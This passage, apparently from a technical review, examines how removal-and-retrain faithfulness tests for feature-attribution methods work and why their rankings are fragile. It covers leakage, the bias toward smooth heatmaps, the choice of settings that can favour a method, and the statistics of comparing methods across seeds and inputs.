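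RACU divides the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the area a method would get if its first removal brought performance straight down to the level of a fully masked text. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 90, 80 and 50% at 0, 50 and 100% masked, and a method gives 90, 65 and 50%. The first area is 7.5 points and the second is 25, so RACU is 30%. If the method's accuracy at 50% masked were 85%, worse than random, RACU would be −10%.

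Madsen and colleagues tested eight text datasets: two of film reviews, two of medical records, one of sentence pairs (SNLI), and three of artificial question-answering tasks (bAbI). They used two architectures, RoBERTa and an LSTM with an attention layer. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word. Every score is an average over five seeds. The table gives RACU in percent for two of the datasets, with 95% confidence intervals.

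| Method | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, LSTM | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5 (33.0 to 39.5) | – | 77.7 (69.6 to 87.3) | – |
| Gradient | 18.7 (15.2 to 23.8) | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 73.0 (65.4 to 82.1) | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) |
| Input×Gradient | −10.7 (−16.4 to −4.0) | 41.0 (40.5 to 41.4) | 53.9 (29.8 to 64.6) | 22.4 (10.0 to 38.3) |
| Integrated Gradients | **−13.9** (−18.9 to −8.9) | **56.7** (55.6 to 57.7) | 25.9 (16.8 to 34.4) | **−27.9** (−77.0 to −9.9) |

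Integrated Gradients is the best method for RoBERTa on SNLI, but the worst for the LSTM on SNLI and for RoBERTa on bAbI-3. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so they could not recommend one method for all text classifiers. Integrated Gradients took about two-thirds of their computing time.

The negative score on SNLI corresponds to a small difference in accuracy. The evaluators mask only one of the two sentences, and the LSTM's accuracy is still 67% with the other alone, compared with 78% with both. That range is only 11 points, so a RACU of −13.9% means that accuracy was on average at most about 1.5 points above the random control. The wide interval on bAbI-3 may partly reflect unstable training, since even on complete texts RoBERTa's accuracy there was 81%, with an interval from 61 to 88%.

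Madsen and colleagues suggest that the intervals indicate what to expect from an individual model, but a confidence interval for an average is narrower than the range of individual results. With five seeds, individual models vary about 2.2 times as much as their mean. Even that wider range would apply to chains of retrained models, so it would not show how faithful one deployed model's explanations are.

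### One token at a time

Recursion can still miss redundant words if the evaluator masks many at once. Madsen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, masking one token per step, up to ten tokens. For the gradient with RoBERTa on bAbI-3, masking ten tokens one at a time reduced performance to 30%, whereas masking about 30 tokens in one step had left it at 65%.

They report that their general conclusions held, including the dependence on model and task, but some of the rankings behind those conclusions reversed. With the LSTM and 10% steps, Integrated Gradients had the highest score on the IMDB film reviews and the lowest on all three bAbI tasks. With single-token steps, it was the worst on IMDB and among the best on bAbI. The comparison is imperfect because ten tokens are only about 5% of an average IMDB review, while RACU covers the whole curve. A method may identify the few most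 important words well and do badly on the rest.

### How the remaining words can reveal the answer

A retrained model can also learn to recognise the class from the way information was removed. It may use the shape of the removed area, which Rong and colleagues describe as mask leakage, or the words that remain, which Madsen and colleagues describe as class leakage.

Suppose "and" occurs in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A classifier that uses only this word gets 60% right. The attribution method ranks "and" as evidence for the positive class but gives it little importance in negative reviews, so the evaluator masks it only in the positive ones. The word now appears only in negative reviews. A retrained classifier can label those 40 reviews negative and the rest positive, so removing evidence has raised accuracy to 70% (140 of 200).

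The leak arises because the attributions explain the correct label. Explaining the model's prediction instead would probably change little on the training texts, where the prediction is usually the correct label. On bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, performance rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. But leakage can still change a ranking if one method leaks more than another.

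### Evidence with a negative sign

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) suggest why the methods did worse than random pixels. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so those with negative attributions stay in the image longest, and they can still be useful.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "truck" and "car", and the wheels raise the truck output from 2 to 3 and the car output from 0 to 2. The probability of "truck" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the wheels get a negative attribution for "truck" even though they raised its output. If the dataset also contains cats and birds, ROAR can leave the wheels in place, and a retrained network can learn a lot from them.

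Ranking features by absolute value fixes this. In one example with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the features removed, it lowered retrained accuracy to about 6% below the random control. Similarly, Hooker and colleagues had already found in 2018 that the three standard methods did slightly better than random when they squared the attributions, which gives the same order as absolute values. Whether these methods do worse than random therefore depends on how the evaluator treats negative attributions.

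Squaring did not explain the much larger lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

### Does ROAR reward smooth heatmaps?

Removing one compact region lowers retrained accuracy more than removing scattered pixels, even when the region's position is random. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared the two on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. With half the image removed, retrained accuracy was 71.0% for random pixels and 28.2% for a random rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. The rectangle is chosen without using any model, yet it would look like an excellent explanation compared with ROAR's usual control of scattered pixels. Part of VarGrad's lead may therefore come from the shape of the regions it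 marks for removal. This would also help explain the reversed order in the ImageNet table, since scattered pixels preserve more of a picture than one compact region does.

Song and colleagues then smoothed existing heatmaps, either with a slight blur or by replacing each value with the highest in its 3×3 neighbourhood. They compared nine kinds of heatmap on three datasets with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed, for 81 comparisons in all.

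| Test | Blur improved the score | Neighbourhood maximum improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Smoothing uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues express this with the data processing inequality. If $Z$ stands for the model and explainer, $A$ for the heatmap, $\tilde A$ for its smoothed version and $X$ for the image, then

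$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information.

They also construct a case in which processing a heatmap removes all its information about the model but improves its score. An image has two random pixels, and the label always equals the first. The original heatmap marks the pixel that the model or explainer treats as important. If that is the second pixel, ROAR removes it, and a retrained classifier can still predict the label from the first. The processed heatmap always marks the first pixel, so ROAR always removes the information about the label. The processed heatmap scores better because it marks the pixel that predicts the label, regardless of which pixel the model used.

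The smoothing experiment is weaker evidence of a fault than this example. Blurring a noisy photograph adds no information either, but it can make the picture a better estimate of the scene. Smoothing a heatmap may also make it rank regions more accurately by removing some of its noise. That explanation is less plausible for the random rectangle. Song and colleagues also found that smoothness alone predicted much of the score. On each dataset, a linear fit to the differences between neighbouring attributions explained 82 to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

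ROAR is still used, and Sarpong and Commey consider it among the more defensible faithfulness tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10 to support a new method. With half the pixels removed, retrained accuracy was about 30%, significantly lower than for the competing methods. The paper concludes that its method identifies the essential features most accurately. However, accuracy alone cannot show whether the gap arises for that reason or because the removed regions differ in shape.

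### Moving the image instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to deleting pixels at all. A pixel stays fully informative until the evaluator removes it, so a retrained classifier may need only one surviving pixel. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. The attribution (1, 2) matches this difference and (2, 1) does not, but with either attribution, accuracy under ROAR may fall only after both pixels are removed.

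GOAR treats the attribution as a direction and subtracts it from the image. The resulting image may contain patterns that reveal the class, so the evaluator adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the image realistic again. After retraining, the score is the number of examples the classifier has got wrong at any stage so far.

Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 64 features that each helped separate two classes. They mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. The ROAR and ROAD scores did not change, while GOAR responded most strongly to the correct direction. This is a hard case for pixel removal because the remaining features can stand in for the removed ones. They also compared the scores with true importance in simple models on three tabular datasets, using six measures of agreement. In all 18 comparisons,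 GOAR correlated positively with true importance and ROAR correlated negatively.

However, GOAR measures something different. Subtracting an attribution makes sense if its values describe a direction in the input, but many heatmaps are meant only to rank pixels. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels can be appropriate for such rankings. GOAR also still retrains the classifier, and the diffusion model's errors can affect the score.

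### Staying closer to the original model

Several newer tests let a model adapt to missing features without training a new one from scratch for every attribution method. Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked features and retrain only the original network's final layer. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the test still depends on the features the original network learned to detect. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. But the final layer is still trained on images the attribution method has altered, so some leakage remains possible.

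Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and using it for every attribution method. The random masks have no connection to any explanation, so the copy cannot learn the class from them. The evaluator also limits how much the test removes. If an input has $n$ elements, fine-tuning masked at most a share $\beta$ of them, and the explanation contains $s$ elements, the share of the explanation to remove is

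$$\alpha=\min\big(\alpha_0,\ \beta n/s\big)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share the evaluator would otherwise have chosen. For a text of 1,000 words, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an explanation of 400 words, the evaluator removes at most 100 of the 400, chosen at random. The amount of missing text then stays within what the copy saw in training.

Zheng and colleagues tested the score by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explainer's output, so they knew the correct order in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier scores did on images, time series and text. This shows that a score can detect noise in one explainer, but it is weaker evidence that the score can rank two different methods, one with compact heatmaps and one with scattered ones. The score is also still measured on a fine-tuned copy, which may use features differently from the original.

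### Deploying the model that was tested

Evaluators don't need a retrained copy if developers train the original model to handle masking before they deploy it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They leave half the texts in each training batch complete and mask each of the others at a random rate between 0 and 100%. The evaluator can then mask the top-ranked tokens, recompute the attributions and repeat, as in Recursive ROAR but with no further training. The score describes the deployed model and can be computed for a single text.

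Masked fine-tuning did not lower average performance on complete texts, although it took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the bAbI tasks. Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the model by comparing its internal activations on them with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Models with ordinary fine-tuning often failed this check, while those with masked fine-tuning passed it consistently except in a few cases where every token was masked. Passing doesn't prove that there is no difference, only that the check found none.

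The table compares RACU scores, in percent, for attributions ranked by absolute size.

| Dataset | Method | Recursive ROAR | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Gradient | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 40.4 (38.7 to 43.4) |
| SST-2 | Input×Gradient | 18.6 (14.0 to 22.7) | 23.5 (22.4 to 25.4) |
| SST-2 | Integrated Gradients | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) | 45.3 (42.5 to 49.4) |
| bAbI-2 | Gradient | 57.8 (55.8 to 59.8) | 96.3 (93.5 to 103.1) |
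| bAbI-2 | Input×Gradient | 48.1 (44.6 to 51.3) | 92.0 (88.9 to 94.5) |
| bAbI-2 | Integrated Gradients | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) | 98.3 (94.4 to 103.8) |

On bAbI-2, Integrated Gradients moves from last place to first, though its lead over the gradient is well within the uncertainty. All the scores rise, which Madsen and colleagues attribute partly to the absence of class leakage. They also say the new scores vary less between seeds, but in this table the intervals are narrower in only two of the six rows.

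Training with masks changes the model, which may come to rely on different words, so the higher scores don't show that the attribution methods became better at explaining the original model. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, a similar change in training reversed the ranking of LIME and Anchors.

Masked training also favours methods that work by masking. On SST-2, a method that masks one token at a time and keeps the sign of the effect scored 171%. Scores above 100% are possible because removing all the evidence for one class can push the model towards the other, making it less accurate than on fully masked text. A search for the most damaging order of removal scored 187%, but it optimises what the test measures, so its high score is weak evidence that it explains the model better.

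The method cannot evaluate a model already in use unless its developers trained it this way. It also relies on RoBERTa having learned to handle mask tokens during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues leave models that generate text from left to right to future work, and expect masking to be harder to support in those models.

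## Can the settings be chosen so that a preferred method wins?

A researcher who knows that settings affect the ranking can look for settings that favour a particular attribution method. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried this in 2024. In their opening example, they compared LRP, Saliency (the plain gradient) and KernelSHAP on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used a deletion test, in which lower scores are better, and changed only what replaced the removed pixels.

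| Method | Uniform noise | Blur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** | −5.88 |
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 | +2.73 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 | +0.93 |

Saliency ranks first when the replacement is noise, and LRP moves from last place to first when it is blur. Both replacements are common in the literature, so someone who saw only one of these columns would have little reason to question its ranking.

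### Searching the allowed settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let $F_m(a)$ be the score of method $m$ under setting $a$, and let $A$ be the set of settings that researchers in the field would accept. The first problem is to improve one method's score and ignore the others:

$$\min_{a\in A} F_m(a)$$

The second is to widen the method's lead over its rivals, or at least to reduce its deficit:

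$$\min_{a\in A}\ \sum_{m'\neq m}\big(F_m(a)-F_{m'}(a)\big)$$

(The printed formula counts $F_m$ only once, however many rivals there are, and maximises the result even though lower scores are better. The published results fit the version above.)

They allowed 18 settings, which are all the combinations of:

- three step sizes (14, 28 or 56 pixels at a time, or 112, 224 or 448 on ImageNet);
- three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur);
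- normalised or unnormalised attributions.

With so few settings, a researcher can try them all. The standard setting for comparison was uniform noise, the middle step size and no normalisation. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) and ImageNet. A ResNet18 classified the ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, a much smaller network, classified images from the other three datasets.

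Wickstrøm and colleagues may have normalised in a way that keeps the pixels in the same order, such as dividing by the standard deviation. If so, the 18 settings include only nine that differ from one another by more than random variation in the noise.

The first search lowered the scores by 66 to 82%. The paper reports improvements of up to 130%, but a score that cannot go below zero cannot fall by more than 100%. Much of the fall also seems to come from a change of scale. The scores look like raw areas rather than averages, so doubling the step size, which halves the number of steps, roughly halves every score. On MNIST, the search reduced LRP's score by 69%, from 25.20 to 7.86. If the new score comes from 14 steps instead of 28, the average per step fell by 38%, from 0.90 to 0.56.

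An optimised score can still mislead when it is compared with a standard one. LRP's optimised score of 7.86 looks far better than Saliency's standard 20.23, but Saliency reaches 6.80 with its own best setting. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against comparing optimised scores for this reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) avoids the problem by recomputing every method's score with the same images, target class, replacement and steps. This prevents anyone from tuning the setting for one method alone, but the shared setting can still be chosen to favour a method, as in the second search.

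### How often the winner changed

The table shows which method came first in the standard setting and in the settings chosen to favour each method. The percentages give the winner's lead over the runner-up, and they stay the same if all the scores double. Bold marks cases where the chosen settings moved the favoured method into first place.

| Dataset | Standard setting | Chosen for LRP | Chosen for Saliency | Chosen for KernelSHAP |
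|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency, 15% | **LRP, 18%** | Saliency, 16% | Saliency, 16% |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency, 14% | Saliency, 2% | Saliency, 15% | Saliency, 15% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP, 3% | LRP, 4% | **Saliency, 2%** | **KernelSHAP, 2%** |
| ImageNet | Saliency, 3% | Saliency, 3% | Saliency, 12% | Saliency, 0.6% |

Choosing settings to favor a method that was not already first worked in three of eight attempts. On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods can win, but the leads are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 500 X-rays, a 2% lead may not hold up on new images. LRP's fall from first place is clearer, since it scored about 26 in the two settings chosen for its rivals, worse than their 20.

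On ImageNet, Saliency stayed first in every comparison the paper prints. But the setting chosen to favor KernelSHAP reduced Saliency's lead to 0.6%, on a sample of only 100 photographs. A researcher who could not make KernelSHAP win could still report that it performs about as well as the best method.

For FashionMNIST, the paper gives two different standard scores for KernelSHAP, 18.28 in one table and 21.45 in the others. The lower figure is probably correct, because in the setting chosen for Saliency, the scores of LRP and Saliency are slightly more than double their standard scores, and KernelSHAP's score of 37.36 fits this pattern only if its standard score was 18.28. Saliency ranks first with either figure, but with the higher one its lead would be 27% and KernelSHAP would be nearly level with LRP.

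### Why a wide spread of scores is not enough

Scores can vary enormously between settings without any change in the ranking. One way to see this is to split each score into three parts:

$$F_m(a)=q_m+h(a)+g_m(a)$$

Here $q_m$ is the method's average score, $h(a)$ is the effect of the setting on all methods, and $g_m(a)$ is its additional effect on method $m$. In the gap between two methods, $h$ cancels:

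$$F_1(a)-F_2(a)=(q_1-q_2)+\big(g_1(a)-g_2(a)\big)$$

Changing a setting can reverse the ranking of two methods only if it shifts their scores by different amounts, and the difference is larger than the gap between their average scores.

On MNIST, the setting chosen for Saliency raised LRP's score by 26.22 points, from 25.19 to 51.41. The other two scores also roughly doubled, as they would if the evaluator had taken twice as many steps, and the order stayed the same. Switching from noise to blur changed LRP's score by only 5.88 points, but Saliency's moved 2.73 points in the opposite direction. LRP had trailed Saliency by 4.96 points, so the combined shift of 8.61 points reversed their order.

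Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that localisation scores are harder to manipulate than faithfulness scores because they have at most one setting to choose, whereas faithfulness scores have at least three. But even one choice can matter. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares heatmaps with several versions of the correct answer for each image. On the MosMed dataset, switching from continuous to thresholded scores changed the best-matching version for 75% of the attribution methods. This result is about how the correct answers rank for each method, not how the methods rank against each other.

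### Mean Resilience Rank

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods in every allowed setting and averaging the ranks. In each setting, the best of $M$ methods gets rank 0 and the worst gets $M-1$. The Mean Resilience Rank of method $m$ is

$$r_m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

where $R_m(a)$ is its rank in setting $a$ and $|A|$ is the number of settings. Lower is better. The two settings in the opening example give:

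| | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank with noise | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank with blur | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean Resilience Rank | 0.33 | **0.17** | 0.50 |

Saliency wins because it never ranks below second. If we add the setting that the search chose for LRP on MNIST, which gives the same order as blur, LRP and Saliency tie at 0.22. If a fourth setting also gave this order, LRP would win by 0.17 to 0.25. Someone who prefers LRP can therefore tilt the average in its favour by proposing several variants of blur, each of them reasonable. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of allowed settings could make manipulation easier. They are less cautious on their conference poster, where they write that ranking "removes the possibility for manipulation".

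Adding methods can also change the winner. Suppose method A beats method B in the first two of three settings, and each method's score is its mean rank (0 is best) divided by the number of methods. With only these two methods, A wins by 0.17 to 0.33. If two weak methods are added that finish behind both A and B in the first two settings, but between B and A in the third, A's ranks become 0, 0 and 3, while B's stay at 1, 1 and 0. B now wins by 0.17 to 0.25, although A still beats it in two of the three settings.

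Across all 18 settings and four datasets, the paper reports these results, with standard deviations:

| Method | Mean Resilience Rank |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.29 ± 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 ± 0.30 |

If every order of the three methods were equally likely, each method would have a mean rank of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The ranks of KernelSHAP and Saliency therefore vary at least as much as random ranks would. LRP's lead of 0.02 over KernelSHAP is about four places in total over 72 rankings. As in Meta-Rank, a narrow win also counts as much as a large one.

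Some of the figures for individual datasets are inconsistent. The three values for each dataset should sum to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST sum to 0.91. LRP has a value of 0.26 on ImageNet with a standard deviation of zero, but a method whose rank never changes can only get 0, 0.33 or 0.67. Saliency has the worst value on ImageNet, 0.41, despite coming first in all four settings whose scores the paper prints. To get that value, it would have to finish last in at least eight of the other 14 settings. Entering the ranks in reverse could explain this, but the printed tables aren't enough to tell whether that happened. The final order of the three methods is therefore weak evidence about which one is best.

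The amount of computation is another limit. On ImageNet, the standard setting takes 224 steps for each image and method, while all 18 settings take 4,704, 21 times as many. For 100 photographs and three methods, running all 18 settings takes about 1.4 million runs of the network. Testing both removal orders and five training seeds would multiply this by ten.

*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) averages each method's ranks over several scores, because the scores have different scales. This reduces the influence of any one score, but each score's settings can still favour a method. Another approach is to use a score whose rankings vary less, such as the symmetric score of Blücher and colleagues, which leaves less room to favour a method through the choice of settings.

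### Selection without intent to cheat

Published results can be selective even if no one deliberately searches for favorable settings. Suppose one team is improving LRP and copies its evaluation from an earlier LRP paper that used blur, while another team works on gradients and follows a paper that used uniform noise. On MNIST, each team would find that its own kind of method ranked first, and both could truthfully say they had followed standard practice. If teams whose methods lose adjust the test or don't publish, the literature will contain mostly wins.

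Wickstrøm and colleagues observe that researchers usually choose settings by judgement, often based on earlier studies. For instance, Stassin and colleagues used 224 steps on ImageNet to match an earlier paper, then chose 14×14 patches for Selectivity to get roughly the same number of steps. Copying earlier settings makes results easier to compare, but those settings differ between studies, as Duan and colleagues also point out.

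Two papers from late 2026 make opposite choices about the replacement value. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's mean colour so that the test does not share Integrated Gradients' black starting image, which avoids an apparent advantage for that method. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanations for models that read documents, gives each test the same replacement values that the attribution methods used, which makes the test match the question the attribution was meant to answer. Both papers report their choice, so readers can at least see the difference.

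A team can also favor its new attribution method by tuning that method's settings carefully and running older methods with their default settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues' 18 settings do not include these choices. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to a method's settings as a separate property to measure.

A study from another field shows more clearly how much selection can achieve. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. It combined nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine results across datasets. All the options were defensible, and together they gave 288 rankings. Eight methods came first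 in at least one ranking, and four others came second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about individual patients, got as high as third. Ten of the 13 methods came last or joint last in at least one ranking.

A researcher acting in good faith would be unlikely to try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic process. They changed one choice at a time, starting with the least conspicuous, and kept whichever option helped the favoured method most. Eight of the 13 methods reached the best rank they could get in any combination, and three more came within one place of it. All but two methods needed at most two changes. Each change might seem reasonable at the time, especially if the first result looked like a mistake.

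Changing a setting after seeing the results can be legitimate, for example when blur turns out to leave the digits readable. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) describes a fine line between legitimate and questionable practice, which researchers cross when a choice serves to confirm their hopes for a particular method. A finished paper seldom shows when its authors made each choice, or why. (Fixing the settings in advance would make this visible.)

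Wickstrøm and colleagues show that researchers could choose settings that make a preferred method win. They did not examine published comparisons for signs of such selection, so their study does not show how many published rankings depend on it.

### Evidence since 2024

No one appears to have repeated the manipulation study directly. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) cites it to argue for standard metrics. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already shown ways to optimise removal-based scores for text.

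The closest recent test on images is the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, who deleted patches in four ways. The table compares their two strongest methods with a random control, and lower scores are better.

| Replacement | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | **0.346** | 0.355 |
| Minimum of the image | **0.323** | 0.327 | 0.476 |
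| White | **0.332** | 0.342 | 0.409 |
| Attention mask | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Someone who prefers either method can find a setting in which it ranks first, but the gap is never more than 0.010, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every row. The choice of setting can do more to hide a weak method. With black patches, all six methods in this comparison score within 0.009 of the random control. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, trails the best method by only 0.012 with black patches, compared with 0.081 under attention masking. Someone promoting HiResCAM could use black patches and report that it was competitive, without mentioning that the random control scored about as well.

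Rankings of language models have the same weakness. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, compared three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment benchmarks. They varied the prompt, the sampling, the number of worked examples and the scoring of answers, using only options with a precedent. On each benchmark, these choices could reverse the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, all six possible orders of the three models occurred. Five of the six orders still occurred when they kept only the options closest to common defaults.

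They also propose a simple measure of how open a comparison is to selection. If A beats B in $N_+$ of the $|A|$ allowed settings and loses in $N_-$, it is

$$\rho=\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{|A|}$$

This is the share of settings in which the order of A and B contradicts the majority order. It is 0 if the order never reverses and at most 0.5. Unlike Mean Resilience Rank, it does not change when a third method is added. In the five MNIST settings for which Wickstrøm and colleagues print scores, Saliency beats LRP three times and loses twice, so the share is 0.4. Those five settings were chosen partly to favour one method or another, so the share over all 18 settings could be quite different.

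An evaluator who copies the settings from an earlier paper but uses different software may be running a different test without knowing it. Li and colleagues ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same stated settings, and its scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, differed by up to 21.7 percentage points. The packages scored different things. For example, one scored the probability of a full answer, while another scored the probability of a letter from A to D.

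## How can a real difference between methods be told from noise?

Suppose attribution method A beats method B by 0.03 on average in an insertion test, where higher scores are better. Whether that lead is more than noise depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, because each kind of claim requires repeating a different part of the experiment:

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A explains this trained network better than B does | The test on more inputs |
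| A explains networks trained in this way better | Training, with new seeds |
| A is the better method in general | The whole comparison, on new datasets and architectures |

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) similarly distinguishes a particular trained model from the training procedure that produced it. A hospital that wants to explain the one classifier it uses can test both methods on many scans and ignore training seeds, but a paper that recommends method A for future classifiers needs to test both methods on classifiers trained with different seeds.

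The claim that one method is better in general is the hardest to support. If neither method were better overall, each would win on a given dataset about half the time, and one of them would win on all of four datasets one time in eight. The chance of one method winning on every dataset falls below 5% only when there are at least six (2 in 64). Even six may be too few, because this calculation assumes that the datasets are independent, and handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing have more in common with each other than either has with satellite images.

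### More images cannot replace more seeds

Suppose an evaluator trains $S$ copies of a network and tests both methods on the same $N$ inputs with each copy. The variance of the mean difference $\bar d$ is then roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is how much A's average lead varies from one copy to another and $\sigma_{\text{input}}$ is how much it varies from one input to another. (A fuller version has a third term for inputs whose lead depends on the seed. It is divided by $S\times N$, so it is usually small.)

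For example, one method might lead another by 0.03 on 2,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across training seeds and 0.20 across images. An evaluator with a single network can measure only the variation across images, which gives a standard error of $0.20/\sqrt{2000}$, or 0.0045. The lead is almost seven times that, so it looks conclusive even though it is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds.

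| Trained copies | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ignoring the seed | 0.0045 | 0.021 to 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.0184 | −0.021 to 0.081 |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 0.009 to 0.051 |

The first interval is correct for that one network but far too narrow as a claim about training. With five copies, the interval is 0.03 ± 0.051, which includes zero, so B could be the better method on average. With 20 copies, it is 0.03 ± 0.021, which excludes zero. These two intervals multiply the standard error by 2.78 and 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96, because so few seeds give only a rough estimate of the seed deviation. Testing the five copies on an unlimited number of images would only lower the standard error from 0.0184 to 0.0179.

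Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in terms of correlation in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If $k$ measurements each have variance $v$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{v}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, v$$

The first term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but the second approaches $\rho v$. In the invented case, all 2,000 images share one network, so their differences have a correlation of 0.0016/0.0416, or about 0.04. Even this small correlation keeps the standard error at 0.040, however many images the evaluator adds.

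Averaging over seeds also helps less when the runs share other choices, such as the data split. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this effect on accuracy in five tasks. When they varied only the initial weights, an average of up to 100 runs was never more reliable than an average of about two fully independent runs, because the runs all shared one data split and the same tuned settings. When they also varied the split, data order and other random choices, the average was as reliable as one from between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

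A standard deviation over a few seeds is easy to mistake for a margin of error. With three seeds, the number used in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, the 95% margin of error on a mean is about 2.5 standard deviations. The standard deviations in that study are at most 0.02. If two architectures both have a standard deviation of 0.02, the margin on the difference between their means is about 0.045, which is larger than the gap between the study's two worst architectures.

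Retraining takes a lot of compute, but better statistics can sometimes reduce the number of retrainings needed. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) studied a related problem: how to evaluate methods that estimate which training examples influenced a model. The standard score requires retraining on many subsets of the data, with several seeds for each. By estimating the variance of the training noise and correcting for it, they matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Their correction is specific to that score, and nobody appears to have tried a similar one for deletion or insertion.

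The largest source of variation can also differ between scores for the same model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measured this for scores of automatically written descriptions of a language model's internal features. On Apertus-8B, the random draw accounted for 47% of the variance in one score and paraphrasing for 5%. In another score, the draw accounted for 8% and paraphrasing for 57%. An evaluator who repeated only the draw would get a fair idea of the uncertainty in the first score but almost no idea of the uncertainty in the second.

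### Pairing the comparison

Both attribution methods can run on the same images and networks, so the evaluator should analyse the difference in scores for each image instead of comparing two averages. Some images lose their class easily whichever method made the heatmap, so the two methods' scores tend to rise and fall together, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correlation between the two methods' scores is 0.68, the differences have a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{2(1-0.68)} = 0.20$, as in the invented case. Treating the scores as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.0079 for the mean difference instead of 0.0045.

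Pairing by seed can help even more. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their seed, then trained each copy a little further on texts with the gendered pronouns swapped to weaken its association between gender and occupation. The correlation they used to measure this association ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. These ranges overlap considerably, but comparing each copy before and after the extra training showed an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

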